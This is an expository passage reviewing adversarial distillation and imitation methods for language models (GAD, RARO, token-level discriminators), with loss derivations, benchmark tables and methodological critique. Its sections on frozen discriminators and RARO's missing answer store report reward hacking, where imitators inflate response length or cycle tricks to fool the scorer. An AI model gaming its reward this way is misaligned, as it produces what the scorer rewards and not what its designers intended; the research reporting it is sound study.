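Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea with much larger networks in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, calling their method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Their demonstrator was GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model that outputs text but not token probabilities. They collected its responses to 200,000 prompts from real users and trained imitators with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

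The discriminator starts as a copy of the imitator with an added output layer. It processes the prompt and the complete response, and its output at the last token is the score $D(y)$. For each prompt, it learns to score the demonstrator's response $y_E$ above the imitator's response $y$, using the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal L_D=-\log\sigma\big(D(y_E)-D(y)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

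This loss has a familiar solution. Let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities that the demonstrator and the imitator give to a response. If a pair $(a,b)$ arrives in random order, the probability that $a$ is the demonstrator's is

$$\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b)+q(a)\,p(b)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right).$$

The ideal score is therefore $\log(p/q)$, plus a constant that may differ between prompts. AIRL assigns this reward to single steps, and GAD assigns it to the whole response.

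Maximising the average of $\log(p/q)$ over the imitator's own responses minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises responses that the demonstrator would never give but only lightly penalises leaving out responses that the demonstrator does give. In the repeated left-or-right choice, an imitator that always goes left has a divergence of only $\log 2$, while the coin-flipper's is infinite. Chi and colleagues observed this tendency in a toy experiment, where the GAD imitator concentrated on some of the demonstrator's common outputs and the supervised one spread its outputs over all of them. They consider this concentration an advantage for distillation, though it is a disadvantage if the aim is to match the demonstrator's trajectory distribution.

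The policy update uses GRPO, a policy-gradient method without a separate value network. The imitator writes eight responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token in that response. The division removes the scale of the score differences, so eight evenly spaced scores from 5.00 to 5.07 produce the same update as eight from 5 to 12. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), a follow-up, argues that the key challenge for GAD is now turning the discriminator's scores into updates.

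To measure quality, Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each of 500 held-out prompts, then rate its answer and the evaluated model's for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A score near 50 seems to mean the two are equally good. The demonstrator scored 51.7, with an average response of about 330 tokens. The table gives the imitators' scores and their response lengths, rounded to the nearest ten tokens.

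| Imitator | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | Length, supervised | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 320 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 410 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 320 | 440 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 330 | 370 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 390 |

GAD also beat supervised fine-tuning for every model on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning often did not improve the models. Human judges preferred GAD's responses more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

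These are measures of quality, though, and supervised fine-tuning does better on more direct measures of resemblance. The supervised imitators' average length was within about 3% of the demonstrator's, while GAD's responses were 13% to 33% longer. The supervised 14B model also shared more short word sequences with the demonstrator than the GAD 14B model did. Chi and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to local patterns, and argue that GAD captures the demonstrator's global style, which they don't measure separately. But length is among the simplest properties of a whole response, and an ideal discriminator would have penalised the excess. The extra length may also have raised GAD's scores, since GPT-4o was rating level of detail.

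Caccia and Larochelle's criticism also applies here. Chi and colleagues sampled from every imitator at a temperature of 0.8 and reported no measure of variety, so some of GAD's advantage might disappear in a comparison with a supervised model sampled at a lower temperature.

### What happens when the discriminator is frozen

Chi and colleagues also tested a fixed discriminator. They fine-tuned an imitator for one epoch, trained a discriminator on its responses for two epochs, and then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the imitator was exploiting it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, four times the demonstrator's average. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving in the way the designer intended. With a discriminator that kept learning, they saw no such runaway growth, although the table shows that some drift in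 length remained. (They also chose which version of each model to evaluate partly by whether its response length was acceptable.)

GAD needs the two networks to start at similar levels. Both therefore go through a warm-up epoch, in which the imitator learns by supervised fine-tuning and the discriminator learns to tell its responses from the demonstrator's. For the 7B model, removing the imitator's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7. Removing the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below supervised fine-tuning alone. Using a larger, 7B discriminator with the 3B imitator lowered the imitator's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with GAIL's usual cross-entropy loss lowered the same imitator's score by one point. Chi and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs, so the smaller of these differences may be noise.

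### Comparing answers without seeing the reasoning

In GAD, the discriminator receives everything the imitator writes. Cai and colleagues use a discriminator that compares two answers and can return a tie. Their imitator writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, but they give the discriminator only the question and the two answers, because the demonstrations contain no reasoning to compare with the imitator's.

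They call the method RARO and tested it with demonstrations from three sources. For Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, GPT-5 supplied the solutions. For harder mathematics, the demonstrations were the reference answers in a public dataset. For poetry, they used about 40,000 published poems, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them.

One language model serves as both imitator and discriminator. As discriminator, it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it is trained by reinforcement learning instead of with a differentiable loss. On the mathematics problems, the discriminator receives a reward of 1 for identifying the demonstrator's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it should declare a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. The imitator receives 1 if the discriminator picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. GRPO updates both roles in the same batch.

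The table compares RARO with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning whose reward comes from a program that checks the answer. The scores are accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the imitator's poem to the human one.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | With answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
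| Mathematics, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, 3B | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 2.3% | 7.8% | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 2.3% | 17.2% | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Much of the gain probably comes from the reasoning. The supervised models learned to give answers without working them out, and a longer token limit didn't help them on Countdown. RARO scored 33.1% on Countdown with a limit of 256 tokens, below supervised fine-tuning, and matched it at 512. For mathematics at 7B, the strongest baseline without an answer checker rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. It reached 49.3%, so RARO's lead over it is smaller but still clear.

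Cai and colleagues found reward hacking when the discriminator could forget the imitator's past answers, though they didn't test a frozen discriminator. Normally, half of the discriminator's training pairs come from a store of these answers. Without this store, the imitator cycled through tricks that each fooled the discriminator for a while. Rewards began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the discriminator declared a tie every time. The 1.5B model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 35.4%, about the level of supervised fine-tuning. Removing the discriminator's written reasoning also led to constant ties, and accuracy fell to 35.9%. On poetry, rewards oscillated even with the full method.

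The trained discriminator generalises to new answers. When it ran a knockout tournament among 16 of the 7B model's answers to each held-out mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The discriminator had no demonstrator's answer to compare them with, so it can't have relied on recognising one.

The discriminator seems to have learned to judge quality more than to recognise an author. Cai and colleagues prompt it to decide which mathematics answer is correct, and training rewards it for choosing the demonstrator's. This suits tasks where the demonstrator is usually right and the aim is to be right too, but it doesn't push the imitator to reason as the demonstrator does. An imitator could contradict itself throughout its reasoning without being penalised if its answer was good.

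### A score for every token

Fanconi and colleagues label an output positive if its final answer matches the demonstrator's, but they do show their discriminator the reasoning. It can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one, and each score depends on the question and all the text up to that point.

Fanconi and colleagues average these scores over the response and apply the resulting update to every token, as GAD does with its single score, so tokens don't get individual credit during training. Averaging can also weaken the signal. If an error three-quarters of the way through a response lowers every later score by 4 points, the average falls by only 1, while the last token's score falls by 4.

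The denser scores were also less stable. On school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, a 7B model reached 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the last token, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token and 38.4% when it scored every token. Supervised fine-tuning reached 70.1%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the drop to the discriminator's misclassifications, which they say make the reward noisier when scoring is dense. A newer 4B model scored about 90% with either the densest or the sparsest reward, so the size of the drop depends on the model.

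The advantage of dense scores is that they can locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions, changed one number or arithmetic operator in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in score between consecutive tokens. The drop was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The test favoured the discriminator because it had trained on solutions with the same kinds of changes.

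*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward for each token. It then extracts this reward from the fine-tuned model and uses it to train the model further with a token-level policy gradient, without an adversarial discriminator.

A token-level score can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. Suppose a response states a patient's allergy incorrectly in its first paragraph and correctly in its last. The score may not drop until the last paragraph, which would penalize the correct statement. A whole-response discriminator receives both statements, but its single score can't indicate which one is wrong. In a 400-token response with a ten-token error, the other 390 tokens share the penalty, and training has to compare many responses to separate good tokens from bad ones. SeqGAN's completions could link the low score to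 the first statement if responses that begin with a false claim tend to end with lower scores, but generating completions for every token of a long response takes a lot of compute.

### Contradictions between distant passages

None of these studies tests whether the discriminator detects a contradiction between distant passages. SeqGAN's synthetic sequences and poems were only 20 tokens long. Chi and colleagues measured overall quality and preference, and Cai and colleagues measured correct answers and preferred poems. Fanconi and colleagues did test for specific faults, but the faults were changed numbers or operators, which usually conflict with the calculation right next to them. They also acknowledge that they didn't evaluate long-context tasks.

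The discriminators in the three recent adversarial methods are language models that can relate any two tokens in their input, so their architecture allows them to detect such a contradiction. They may not learn to do so, because tone or length may be enough to identify the imitator, just as a single cue was probably enough for the navigation classifiers.

The navigation test for long-range detection has an equivalent in text. An experimenter could take a demonstrator's response that gives the day of a meeting at the beginning and again at the end, and write four versions: Tuesday both times, Wednesday both times, Tuesday then Wednesday, and Wednesday then Tuesday. Each day appears equally often in each position among the consistent and the inconsistent versions, so it is impossible to tell from a short passage which kind it came from. If the discriminator scores the consistent versions higher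 on average, it has compared the two ends of the response.
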